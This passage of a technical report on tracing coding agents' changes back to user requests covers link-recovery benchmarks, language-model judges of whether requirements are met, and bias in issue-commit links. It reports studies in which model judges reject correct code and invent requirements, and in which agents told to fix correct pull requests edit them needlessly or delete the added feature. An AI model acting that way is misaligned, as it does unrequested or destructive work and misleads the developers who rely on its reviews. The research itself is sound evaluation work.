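| Debate | Conservative | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| Debate | Comprehensive | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% |

F2 is a version of the F-score that favors recall:

- F2 = 5PR/(4P + R)

F2 is 5 × true links found ÷ (5 × true links found + 4 × true links missed + false links). Missing one true link therefore lowers F2 as much as proposing four false ones. The usual argument for this weighting is that an analyst can reject a false link by reading it but may have to search the whole system for a missing one. For the feedback use case, the single agent with the conservative prompt found four of the six files and proposed four wrong ones, so its F2 was 20/(20 + 8 + 4), or 62.5%.

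Much of the single agent's high recall comes from the prompt. With the conservative prompt, reading the whole repository raised recall by only 8 percentage points over retrieval. Adding the instruction to prefer false links to missed ones raised recall by another 30 points and cut precision by more than half. On F2, retrieval with the comprehensive prompt did about as well as the single agent with either prompt. Debate scored three or four points higher.

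An iTrust use case shows where debate helps. A health-care worker views a lab procedure along with the names of the patient and the technician, but the procedure's record holds only their ID numbers. The code that turns an ID into a name is in a file documented as handling authentication. With the conservative prompt, the single agent missed this file and found only one of the six correct files. Debate with the same prompt found three, including this one. With the comprehensive prompt, debate found a fourth but proposed 16 files in all.

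The share of true links recovered also varied widely between systems, which the averages don't show. Debate with the comprehensive prompt recovered 83.4% of the true links in eTour but only 50.4% in Dronology. One Dronology requirement, that every waypoint must have a longitude, latitude and altitude, accounts for 76 of that system's 393 true links. The single agent found two of those 76 links with the conservative prompt and 28 with the comprehensive one. A user who tells a coding agent to follow some rule everywhere in the code creates a similar requirement.

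Newer models may do better than GPT-5, but a better model doesn't necessarily raise both precision and recall. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in LiSSA, average precision rose by 15.8 points and recall fell by 8.7.

*R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on iTrust, with a precision of 75.6% and a recall of 70.5%. The results aren't comparable, because it divides the system into 335 requirements and 1,818 pieces of code, compared with 131 and 226 in the other study. Its figures are also inconsistent, since it credits the method with finding all 1,156 true links in its data, which would mean a recall of 100%.

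### What these rates mean for an auditor

Suppose an auditor wants to trace a system that has 100 true links and reads every link the software proposes. At the average rates above, the work would look like this:

| Method | Links to read | True links found | True links still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, conservative prompt | 97 | 42 | 58 |
| Debate, comprehensive prompt | 290 | 71 | 29 |
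| Single agent, comprehensive prompt | 454 | 81 | 19 |

With debate, the auditor reads about four proposed links for each true one. The ratio varies by system, from about three in eTour to almost seven in iTrust.

Each additional true link takes more reading to find. Across the three systems combined, the single agent proposed 1,697 more links than debate and found 106 more true ones, so the auditor would read 16 extra links for each extra true link. Debate missed 305 true links among the roughly 43,800 pairs it didn't propose, so searching for them by hand would take even more reading, about 143 pairs for each true link.

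Link errors also distort what the trace shows about an agent's work, and a single missed link can cause two false alarms. In the export task, H5 adds the help text that R3 requires. If the software misses that link, R3 has no change linked to it and looks unfinished, which falsely suggests underreach. H5 has no requirement linked to it and looks like an orphan, which falsely suggests overreach.

A false link, by contrast, hides real faults. Software might link R4, the exit code, to H8, the retry loop for uploads, because both concern failures. The agent never implemented R4 and nobody asked for H8, but that link in the matrix would make R4 look implemented and H8 look requested.

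Constraints are an exception. A false link between the new JSON function and R2 would wrongly suggest that the agent had broken the CSV constraint.

Missed links are more likely to falsely suggest overreach than underreach. R1 has four linked hunks, so its row stays occupied unless the software misses all four. Each of the five justified hunks has only one link, so if the software missed 29% of links at random, one or two would look like orphans. Real misses aren't random, and they probably fall most often on changes that share no words with the request, such as imports.

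An auditor who reads every proposed link can remove the false ones and then check each empty row and column by hand. If the auditor skips that reading, false links might fill the rows of requirements that the agent never implemented. In eTour, debate with the comprehensive prompt proposed about 14 files per use case, while the true average is about five. The published scores count correct and incorrect links, so they don't show how often a method proposes nothing for a requirement that has no code.

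### How the wording of requirements affects recovery

Hey and Frattini checked 189 use cases from eTour and iTrust for 28 kinds of quality defect, such as vague pronouns or overlong steps. They ran five link-recovery methods and estimated how the defects affected the results. Only 16 kinds varied enough in the data to analyze, and 13 of those had at least a weak effect.

Several defects made recovery worse: long steps, negatives, pronouns that refer to something earlier, and sentences that don't begin with a noun phrase, which often leave out who or what performs the action. Splitting one function among several use cases also made recovery worse, because each use case then contains only some of the clues.

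Other supposed defects made links easier to recover. Including implementation details in requirements tended to improve recovery, probably because they use the same terms as the code, although guides to writing requirements advise against it. Use cases that mixed alternative steps into the main sequence were also easier to trace.

Use cases that combined several functions also had higher precision, but this may be partly an artifact. The researchers measured this defect by counting a use case's true links. One of the five methods always returns 20 files, so it automatically scores higher on use cases with more true links.

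The accuracy of code comments matters as well. Banerjee and colleagues found that some of eTour's comments, translated from Italian, were wrong. According to one, a function returns null when it finds a match, but it actually returns null when there is no match. Retrieval can still use the words in such a comment, but a language model that relies on its meaning may produce the wrong result. Comments could mislead a reviewer of an agent's work in the same way. If the agent had described its retry loop as making exports more reliable, software might well have linked the loop to the export request.

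Prompts to coding agents, such as "make it do the same for the other one, but don't touch the tests", often use unclear pronouns and leave out subjects, which makes requirement-to-code links harder to recover. A reviewer who splits the prompt into requirements can replace the pronouns, name the missing subjects, and keep the original wording beside the new version.

### Tracing one request to one diff

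Tracing a single diff should be easier in some ways than tracing a whole system. In the export task, five of the 32 possible pairs of requirement and hunk (16%) are true links, a much larger share than in the whole-system benchmarks. A model can read the entire diff at once, and an agent that has just read the request may reuse its words in the code.

*On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts* (Vogelsang, Korn and colleagues, 2025) is the closest small-scale test of requirements against lines of code. It used five simple games of 141 to 220 lines each, with 94 requirements, 70 of which the code implemented. GPT-4o correctly judged whether a requirement was implemented 96% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering yes. When it had to name the lines that implemented a requirement, precision was 67% and recall 79%. Recall was close to that of the single agent with the comprehensive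 prompt, but precision was almost four times as high.

Deliberately flawed wording made little difference in these games. Replacing another 10% of the requirements with flawed versions lowered the accuracy of the yes-or-no judgments by about one percentage point and had no significant effect on tracing requirements to lines of code. Contradictions and ambiguities did more harm than vague pronouns or the passive voice. Hey and Frattini's finding that pronouns hurt link recovery may reflect their choice of methods, since four of their five methods only compare texts for similarity.

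The games don't show whether a model can recognize unrequested code, because the researchers scored line tracing only for implemented requirements. A model could link code to requirements with high precision and still lack this ability. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues estimated in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* that 66% to 87% of the changes to production code in bug-fixing commits contribute to the fix. A program that linked all the production code changes in these commits to the bug would have a precision of 66% to 87% and a recall of 100%, but it would never identify a change that doesn't contribute to the fix.

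People don't always agree on which changes are orphans either. For 14.3% of the production-code lines in that study, at most two of the four labelers chose the same label. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was part of the fix or unrelated to it. Software can't be expected to classify such lines reliably when careful readers disagree about them.

*SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark in which agents upgrade Python packages, comes closest to a full backward trace of a diff. To write the upgrade tasks, *SWE-Chain* used GPT-5.4 to match each hunk in a new release to one or more items in the release notes. Hunks that only changed documentation got a separate label, and hunks that matched no item were labeled "others". A program checked that the model had labeled every hunk and hadn't invented any, and sent the work back if either check failed.

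The creators repeated this ten times on their largest diff, which had 986 hunks in 102 files. On average, two runs gave a hunk exactly the same labels 93.7% of the time. The model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes in every run. The creators didn't report a comparison with links made by people.

The model then searched the "others" group for changes in behavior that the release notes didn't mention, which produced 95 of the benchmark's 1,660 tasks. Developers probably made those changes deliberately, so the release notes were incomplete in these cases.

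Research on splitting up mixed commits addresses part of the same problem. *Atomizer* (2026) cites estimates that 11% to 40% of commits in real projects combine unrelated work, and warns that methods based on code dependencies can group changes that are connected in the code but serve different purposes. A backward trace needs each purpose mapped to its pieces of code. According to *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026), that mapping is also needed to connect two separate tasks, dividing a commit into groups and naming the purposes it serves.

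A proper test of link recovery would need real requests, the diffs that implemented them and a person's judgment of whether each hunk serves the request. *STORY2DIFF* (Donato, Franchini and colleagues, 2026) provides the requests and diffs. It pairs each of 7,785 user stories, short requests in the form "As a [role], I want [feature]", with the merged pull request that closed it. The median pull request changed nine files in Java projects and six in Python projects. The data set doesn't record which hunks serve the story, and Donato and colleagues warn that some pull requests may contain unrelated changes. Until someone labels those hunks, the data can't be used to measure how often software mistakes an unrelated change for a requested one.

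## Can a language model judge whether each requirement has been met?

A link in the matrix doesn't show that the code satisfies the requirement, so someone has to check each row. A language model can do part of this work. Given one requirement and the changed code, it classifies the requirement as met, partly met or not met and cites its evidence. The best models tested in 2026 were nearly as accurate as people when the requirements were clear. They still make mistakes, and an agent wrongly told that a requirement is not met may change correct code.

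### The judging task

In the export task, R4 requires a non-zero exit code when the command can't write the file. If the judge finds nothing in the source that does this, it should answer "not met" and point to the function that writes the file. If the command returned a non-zero exit code for a missing folder but not for a folder without write permission, the answer would be "partly met". The agent can use that label to see what remains to be done, but R4 should still count as unmet in requirement recall, because a nightly script could miss a failure.

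A judge also needs a verdict for when it can't tell whether a requirement has been met. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) uses the verdicts satisfied, violated and unknown. Its prompt includes a warning that an agent's claims are not proof, and a program changes the verdict to unknown if the model cites no valid evidence. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), which checks patches against a project's design constraints, adds a neutral verdict for constraints that don't apply, such as a rule about an interface the patch doesn't use.

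Other benchmarks similarly score agents against itemized lists. *OctoBench* (2026) has three models read the log of the agent's run and judge each checklist item separately, then averages their scores. *Harness-IF* checks rules with a text pattern where that is enough, and uses a majority of three votes for rules that need a model's judgment.

### Rejecting correct code

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) tested three models on correct solutions to more than 700 short Python problems from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. The shortest prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest also asked for a fix if the answer was no. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct solutions with the shortest prompt, 22.0% when it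 had to explain its verdict and 11.0% when it also had to offer a fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell from 78.0% with the shortest prompt to 67.0% with the longest, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 59.1% to 53.0%.

Because that study used only correct code, a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), a larger study, paired each correct solution with a buggy one and tested five models. The table gives their error rates on HumanEval, in percent.

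| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | Correct code rejected: with explanation | Correct code rejected: with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted: verdict only | Buggy code accepted: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
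| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

On these problems, every model was stricter with the longest prompt than with the shortest. The models accepted fewer buggy programs but rejected more correct ones, and the rise in wrong rejections was usually much larger than the drop in wrong acceptances. On MBPP, GPT-4o's wrong acceptances fell from 19 to almost none, while its wrong rejections rose from 184 to 451. A team checking safety-critical code might accept that tradeoff, but most users of coding agents probably wouldn't want hundreds of requests to repair working code.

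The exact rejection rates vary between experiments. With a yes-or-no prompt on HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct solutions in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the 2026 study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36.0% with the longest prompt in the main 2026 experiment, but 46.0% in a later experiment in the same paper.

In 48.2% of the 4,190 cases where models rejected correct code, they claimed that the logic was faulty, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another 14.1%, they relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Invented requirements are especially harmful to scope, because an agent that satisfies them does work nobody asked for.

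The models' explanations did not always match their verdicts. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it had usually rejected code that it described as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to do the opposite, accepting code while listing defects in it. When models correctly rejected buggy code, they described the symptom far more reliably than the cause. On HumanEval, GPT-4o got the symptom right in 98.2% of these cases but the type of bug in only 59.1%. An agent that repairs the stated cause could therefore edit the wrong lines.

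### Accepting faulty code

Models can also be too lenient. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' verdicts on 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions with test results. People wrote some of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, it accepted 35% of the faulty functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones.

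Its agreement with the tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. Asking for a rationale hardly changed these results, but it had a larger effect on GPT-4o in Jin and Chen's experiments. The studies used different models, prompts and problems, so it's unclear which difference mattered. One possible reason for the higher acceptance of faulty code is that many of the faulty functions came from a model's attempts at the task, and such mistakes may be harder to spot than planted bugs.

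### How much better newer models are

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a task much closer to checking an agent's work. The judge model reads the log of a coding agent's run, averaging about 49,000 tokens, and decides whether the run meets one written criterion. The benchmark has 843 such decisions, labeled by people. The criteria cover the requested result and the agent's planning, tool use and compliance with project rules.

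Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of satisfied criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unsatisfied ones that it rejects. On this measure, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 85.0%, compared with 90.5% for the human reference. The benchmark excludes vague criteria and criteria that combine several conditions, so models would probably do worse on requirements taken straight from a user's prompt.

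Even a judge with 89.4% accuracy raises many false alarms when an agent has done most of its work correctly. If the agent has met 90 of 100 requirements, and the judge is equally accurate on met and unmet ones, it would catch about nine of the ten unmet requirements but also reject nine or ten of the met ones. Just over half of its "not met" verdicts would be wrong, and the agent's recall would appear to be about 82% instead of 90%.

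Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. Sometimes the judge treated partial evidence as proof that the agent had met the whole criterion, which hides underreach. At other times it added conditions that the criterion didn't contain, which can lead to overreach. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was often too strict, while Gemini and Claude were more likely to overlook a missing step.

### How a wrong verdict leads to unrequested work

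Suppose a judge in the export task decides that R1 is unmet because the JSON option can't compress its output. The developer never asked for compression, but an agent told to resolve every "not met" verdict will add it. If the reviewer accepts the judge's comment as the reason for the new code, the backward trace no longer shows that code as an orphan. Each change should therefore trace to the user's request, not just to a review comment.

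A reviewer's question can influence the code just as a verdict can. In the astropy task from *Adversarial Review*, the reviewing agent asked during planning what would happen if a user called the read method separately. A critic agent, whose job was to challenge the review, didn't reject the question as out of scope. The main agent wrote the unrequested method, and its patch failed.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested what agents do when there is nothing to fix. Three Claude models each reviewed five correct pull requests five times, with instructions to fix any problems and keep changes minimal. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of its 25 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 100% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 80%. In its other five runs, Fable deleted the feature that the pull request had added. The average change ranged from about 8 to 22 lines.

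Comments from another reviewer didn't prevent this. When GitHub Copilot reviewed the same five pull requests and passed its comments to Haiku or Sonnet, each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. When a commercial checker reported no problems, all three models left the code alone in all 75 runs. However, those agents had instructions to fix only the checker's findings, which may explain some or all of the difference. Wynter's company sells the checker.

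Acting on verdicts can also lead an agent to fix too little. In a pull request with four broken function calls, the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had repaired the whole fault in all five runs without the checker. A "not met" verdict should therefore list every place where the judge found a problem and include a warning that the list may be incomplete.

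### Tests as a check on verdicts

Jin and Chen propose a safeguard for cases in which a model rejects code and offers a fix. A program runs the original code and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. The results determine what happens to the verdict:

- If both versions pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary and the program accepts the original.
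- If only the original passes, the fix broke something and the program again accepts the original.
- If only the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the program falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice. If that doesn't settle the matter, the rejection stands.

Averaged over the five models, wrong rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Wrong acceptances rose slightly in most cases. The drop in wrong rejections depends partly on the benchmarks' own tests, which already check the requested behavior, so a developer who had such tests would have little need for the model's judgment.

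If a model also writes the tests, they too may misjudge whether a requirement has been met. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examined model-written tests for 30 tasks. The tests often required details of one specific solution, and they rejected 68.0% of the correct patches from one agent model and 80.9% from another. An automated revision of the tests cut these rates to 34.0% and 48.9%, but wrong acceptances rose by 16.2 and 17.5 percentage points. Another model decided which patches were correct, so these figures also include some judging error.

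*SWE Atlas* (2026) uses a simple check for the opposite fault, tests that are too weak. Each set of tests must pass on the working code and fail after a program replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. Crupi and colleagues excluded 27 problems from their study because a function that did nothing useful could pass the tests.

Carefully prepared tests can show very reliably whether requirements have been met. *GameEngineBench* (2026) tests agents on game projects and maps 1,032 of its 1,114 tests to the requirement they check, so a failed test usually identifies an unmet requirement. Two experts reviewed 195 graded submissions and agreed with every verdict. Few ordinary tasks come with tests like these, but a reviewer can write one for an important requirement, such as R4.

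### Evidence and the wording of the question

Asking for evidence before the verdict seems to work better than asking for an explanation afterwards. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 decide, without running any code, whether two patches would produce the same test results. In one version, the model had to state what each patch changed and trace each test through the code before giving its verdict. On 170 difficult pairs, this raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% but took about 2.8 times as many steps. On 200 patches from a real agent, each compared with a known correct patch, accuracy rose from 87% to 93%.

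Tracing helped the model compare two patches to Django, a Python framework for websites. One patch called a function named `format`. Without the template, the model assumed it was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. When it had to trace the call, it found that the file defined its own `format` function, which would crash on the value the patch supplied. The method may help less with requirements, because these judges could read the tests and had a second patch to compare.

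Jin and Chen's 2025 study also tried prompts that asked for analysis before a verdict. When GPT-4o listed what was required and then checked the code against each item, it accepted 72.0% of the correct HumanEval solutions, up from 52.4%. Describing the required behavior and the code's behavior separately, then comparing them, raised the figure to 85.4%. On MBPP, however, the list prompt lowered acceptance of correct solutions from 63.7% to 48.3%. The study included no faulty code, so part of the improvement on HumanEval may have come from GPT-4o accepting more code regardless of whether it was correct.

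Requiring evidence also helps when one model checks another's review. In *Adversarial Review*, the critic agent at first tended to give in to confident but unsupported replies. The researchers then required it either to cite code that contradicted the review or to mark its objection as an unproven concern, which the reviewer had to settle by citing code. The F1 score for matching human review comments rose from 0.457 to 0.533.

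Asking the model about one requirement at a time is safer. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria into a single question about a coding run, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten percentage points. Asking the same question three to five times and taking the majority answer helped, but further votes added little. A stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a team should test its prompt on the model it plans to use.

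Some requirements must be corrected before anyone can judge whether they have been met. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (Zhou, Towey and Chen, 2026) describes a system for in-car Wi-Fi software that first extracts checkable rules and sets aside vague or contradictory text. The system reported problems in 75 of 222 items. One password requirement gave an example that broke its own rule, and nobody had noticed for more than a year. A second agent then checked the code, and its eight findings included a serious bug that the developers later fixed. The researchers found no false alarms among the findings they inspected, but they didn't measure how many faults the system missed.

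### Whether the judge should be a different model

A model may favor its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models, which is a reason for caution about the self-audit described earlier. But in *Style, Not Self* (2026), models' apparent preference for their own code largely disappeared after the researchers standardized its style. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) compared judges from two companies and found no bias toward code from their own model families.

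A separate reviewer isn't enough by itself. In *Adversarial Review*, an agent passed 77% of 105 programming problems whether it worked alone, criticized its own code, or had its code reviewed by a separate call to the same model. A different model may catch more, since the three leading judges in Peng and colleagues' study shared only about a fifth of their errors on coding tasks.

A program is a better judge than a language model for requirements that a program can check. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, the main model judge gave 5 out of 10 or less for following constraints in 11 of 90 trials where an automated checker found no violation. In another trial, it gave full marks to code with a forbidden import that the checker had detected.

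## Why are links between issues and commits missing, and what bias results?

Many software projects keep a rough trace of their work by linking entries in the issue tracker to the commits that resolve them. Researchers use these issue-commit links to study how developers fix bugs, and benchmark creators use them to collect tasks for coding agents. But developers leave out many links, and the ones they record aren't a random sample.

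### How a link arises and how it goes missing

Developers usually link a commit to an issue by typing the issue number in the commit message, as in "Fixes #123". On GitHub, that phrase also closes the issue once the commit reaches the default branch. Nobody has to confirm that the commit meets all of the issue's requirements, so a closed issue may still have unmet ones.

Researchers find the links by searching commit messages. *Fair and Balanced?* (Bird, Bachmann and colleagues, 2009) used a program that looked for numbers in a known format or near words such as "fixed" and "bug". It discarded release numbers and dates, then checked that each remaining number matched a report in the bug database that showed fixing activity within seven days of the commit. The researchers read 1,500 messages that the program had left unlinked and found only six links it had missed, so almost all the other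 missing links were ones that developers had never written down.

Some developers forget to link commits to issues or don't bother. *Automated Recovery of Issue-Commit Links Leveraging Both Textual and Non-textual Data* (Rostami Mazrae, Izadi and Heydarnoori, 2021) attributes missing links to deadline pressure and a lack of motivation. It cites an analysis of more than half a million GitHub issues in which only 42.2% had links to commits.

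Projects may not require links at all. In *Lack of linkage from MariaDB JIRA to commits*, Petrunia (2013) told other developers of the MariaDB database that no rule required them to record the commit in the issue, and that many issues were closed without a recorded commit. He had linked one issue himself by pasting the commit's web address into a comment. A program that searches only commit messages would miss that link unless the message also contained the issue number.

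Other projects discuss changes by email. Jiang, Adams and colleagues explain in a case study of the Linux kernel that a commit has no link to the emails in which developers reviewed it. The accepted commit may also differ from the patch they discussed, and one discussion can run across several email threads. If developers discussed a fix only by email, the reason for it is in those emails, and a search of the issue tracker won't find it.

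A developer may also fix a small fault without opening an issue, which leaves the commit with no issue to link to. Someone may also close an issue without changing any code, which leaves the issue with no commit. A reviewer who relied on the links alone would mistake the first case for overreach and the second for underreach.

### Do linked fixes resemble the rest?

Bird and colleagues compared the linked bugs in several open-source projects with all the bugs those projects had marked as fixed. In the Apache web server project, 63% of fixed minor bugs had links, compared with 15% of fixed "blocker" bugs, which stop a function from working and have no workaround. Links also became rarer as severity increased in Gnome and in the researchers' own Eclipse data, but not in an older set of Eclipse data collected with a method that missed more links. The researchers had expected developers to take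 more care with severe bugs and link them more often.

The researchers also measured the experience of the person who closed each bug by counting how many bugs that person had already marked as fixed.

| Project | Fixed bugs | Share with a link | Median experience, all fixed bugs | Median experience, linked bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache web server | 1,383 | 49.6% | 26 | 31 |
| AspectJ | 1,121 | 30.6% | 114 | 89 |
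| Eclipse | 113,877 | 30.7% | 188 | 457 |
| Gnome | 117,021 | 38.9% | 179 | 218 |
| NetBeans | 68,299 | 54.9% | 227 | 277 |
| OpenOffice | 33,924 | 8.1% | 149 | 219 |

More experienced people closed the linked bugs in every project except AspectJ, although the evidence for Apache was weak. The person who closes a bug report isn't always the one who wrote the fix, so the closer's experience is only a rough measure of the programmer's.

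A low linking rate doesn't prove that the linked sample is biased, though it makes a larger bias possible. AspectJ was missing more than two thirds of its links, but Bird and colleagues found no bias in the features they tested. Three people had closed 81% of the project's fixed bugs, and each had linked between 20% and 30% of theirs.

This study could compare bugs because the tracker lists every bug marked as fixed. It couldn't do the same for commits because nobody knew which unlinked commits were fixes. For *The Missing Links* (2010), Bachmann, Bird and colleagues had a core developer of the Apache web server annotate all 493 commits from a six-week period. For each commit, the developer compared versions of the code, worked out whether the change fixed a bug, looked for a related report and restored any missing link. The researchers found serious problems in the recorded data. One developer's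 judgment of six weeks in one project is a narrow basis for generalizing, but the annotations include fixes that a search for issue numbers can't find.

### A project that required links

*A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (Nguyen, Adams and Hassan, 2010) tested whether forgotten issue numbers could explain all of this bias. It studied IBM's Jazz project, where developers had to name an issue whenever they submitted a change. Over 14 months, 10,960 of the 13,367 fixed issues (82%) had links.

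Linked and unlinked issues no longer differed measurably in severity. But the developers who fixed linked issues were still more experienced, and the share of issues with links rose from 78.8% at the first milestone to 83.8% at the fifth. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such bias probably comes from how a team works rather than from imperfect linking.

The evidence for this is limited. Because 82% of issues have links, the linked issues overlap heavily with the full set, so a difference between the two is hard to detect, as the paper acknowledges. The rule may have removed the severity bias, or the overlap may have hidden it.

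The rule also covered only the backward direction. It made every change name an issue, but it couldn't make every issue have a change. The researchers read 50 of the fixed issues that had no link and sorted them by how the team had resolved them:

| What happened | Share of the 50 issues |
|---|---|
| Another change appears to have fixed the problem | 50% |
| The team changed something outside the code repository, such as a wiki page | 18% |
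| The issue was a question, announcement or reminder | 10% |
| The issue was invalid | 4% |
| The researchers couldn't tell | 14% |

If the sample is representative, other changes had fixed about 1,200 of the 2,407 unlinked issues. An auditor who looked only at the links would report these as unfinished. The same could happen if a user gave an agent two issues and the fix for the first also resolved the second. The reviewer should then link the change to both issues.

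### Whether the bias harms defect prediction

Researchers first worried about missing links because of defect prediction, which uses past bug fixes to estimate where a program is likely to have more bugs. Bird and colleagues tested BugCache, which keeps a running list of the most likely bug locations. When trained on all the linked bugs in the older Eclipse data, it found about 90% of them at every level of severity. When trained only on minor bugs, it did better on minor bugs than on severe ones. Training it only on bugs closed by experienced people made it worse at finding bugs closed by less experienced people, and vice versa.

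These experiments deliberately exaggerated the bias, and they could test BugCache only on linked bugs. Selecting one kind of bug also leaves less data to learn from. Herraiz (2012), in *The impact of bias in bug-fix datasets for defects prediction*, reported preliminary results in which bias made a negligible difference to predictions of whether code had a bug at all, and sample size explained the difference in performance. Rahman, Posnett and colleagues (2013), in *Sample size vs. bias in defect prediction*, likewise concluded that a larger sample is likely to help prediction more than bias hurts it. A smaller sample could explain why BugCache did worse overall, but not why it did best on the kind of bug it had learned from.

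Issues can also be labeled as the wrong type, which is a separate problem from missing links. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) read more than 7,000 issue reports from five projects and found that 33.8% of those labeled as bugs had led to something else, such as a new feature or updated documentation. On average, 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug. The effect on predictions depends on the data and the method. Nguyen and colleagues ranked packages in Jazz almost identically whether they counted every linked issue as a defect or only the real defects (rank correlation 0.94). But Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2022) concluded that inaccurate labels severely threaten the validity of defect prediction research.

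A biased sample is still unsafe for measuring how often agents overreach or underreach. A prediction model can be useful despite some bias if it puts the riskiest files near the top, but an estimated rate directly reflects the mix of tasks in the sample.

### Tangled commits

Even a correct link can mislead if the commit contains unrelated work. Herzig and Zeller, in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, call a commit tangled when it combines changes for separate purposes, such as a bug fix, a new feature and a cleanup. One commit message in their data was "Fix JRUBY-1080 and JRUBY-1247 on trunk." Such a commit may not cause a developer any trouble, but anyone analyzing the project's history will connect every changed file to both issues.

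A study that classified more than 7,000 commits from five Java projects by hand found that up to 15% of bug fixes were tangled. The researchers labeled a commit only when they had no doubt. According to *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, they couldn't classify 2,498 of 3,047 bug-fixing commits. Of the rest, 298 were tangled and 251 were not. Depending on the unclassified commits, the true share of tangled fixes could be from about 10% to 92%.

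Herzig and Zeller estimated the consequences by using a program to separate the tangled changes and comparing the number of bugs per file before and after. On average, at least 16.6% of source files had a false link to a bug report. This figure is approximate because the program uses rules of thumb and sometimes separates changes wrongly.

*A Fine-grained Data Set* classifies individual lines instead of using all-or-nothing labels. It covers 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 commits that fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. A label counted only if at least three of the four labelers agreed. Only 17% to 32% of all changes corrected the code that caused the bug, although the share was much higher in production code alone.

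Most of the remaining changes were to tests, documentation and other files outside the production code. Many of them belonged with the fix, so counting up to 83% of the changes as overreach would be wrong. The paper estimates that between 3% and 47% of such data is noise, depending on the researcher's purpose.

Tangling doesn't affect all developers equally. In *Mea culpa*, Zhu and Godfrey (2021) studied bugs that needed a change to only one statement. Developers other than the code's original author fixed 44.3% of them. The original authors' fixes tended to be part of larger commits, while other developers' commits focused more on the bug. Linking whole commits to an issue would therefore include more unrelated work when developers fix their own code.

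A link to a whole commit can hide an agent's faults, as the export task shows. Suppose the developer had filed the request as issue 41, and the agent had put all eight hunks in one commit with the message "Fixes #41". The issue has a commit and the commit has an issue, so a trace at this level would give a requirement recall and a scope precision of 100%. But the agent met only two of the four requirements, and the request justified only five of the eight hunks. The link would tie the retry loop for uploads to the issue and hide the missing exit code.

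### How missing links change the estimated rates

Selection can distort the results even if every recorded link is correct and no commit is tangled. As an invented example, suppose an agent completes 800 minor tasks and 200 major ones, each with one issue and one commit. It overreaches in 30% of the minor tasks, perhaps because small requests lead it to tidy the surrounding code, and in 10% of the major ones. It underreaches in 5% of the minor tasks and 30% of the major ones.

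Now suppose that only 40% of the minor tasks have links, compared with 90% of the major ones. An auditor who studies only linked tasks sees 320 minor and 180 major ones. Major tasks make up 20% of the agent's work but 36% of this sample. The last row of the table shows what the auditor would find with the linking rates for minor and blocker bugs in Apache, where links were missing more often for the severe bugs.

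| Tasks examined | Tasks with overreach | Tasks with underreach |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tasks | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| Linked tasks, if 40% of minor and 90% of major tasks have links | 22.8% | 14.0% |
| Linked tasks, if 63% of minor and 15% of major tasks have links | 28.9% | 6.4% |

When links are missing from minor tasks, the auditor underestimates overreach and overestimates underreach. With Apache's rates, both errors are reversed, and underreach appears less than half as common as in the second row. Someone who doesn't know which links are missing can't tell the direction of the error. Making the sample 100 times as large wouldn't correct the percentages, but it would make them look more certain.

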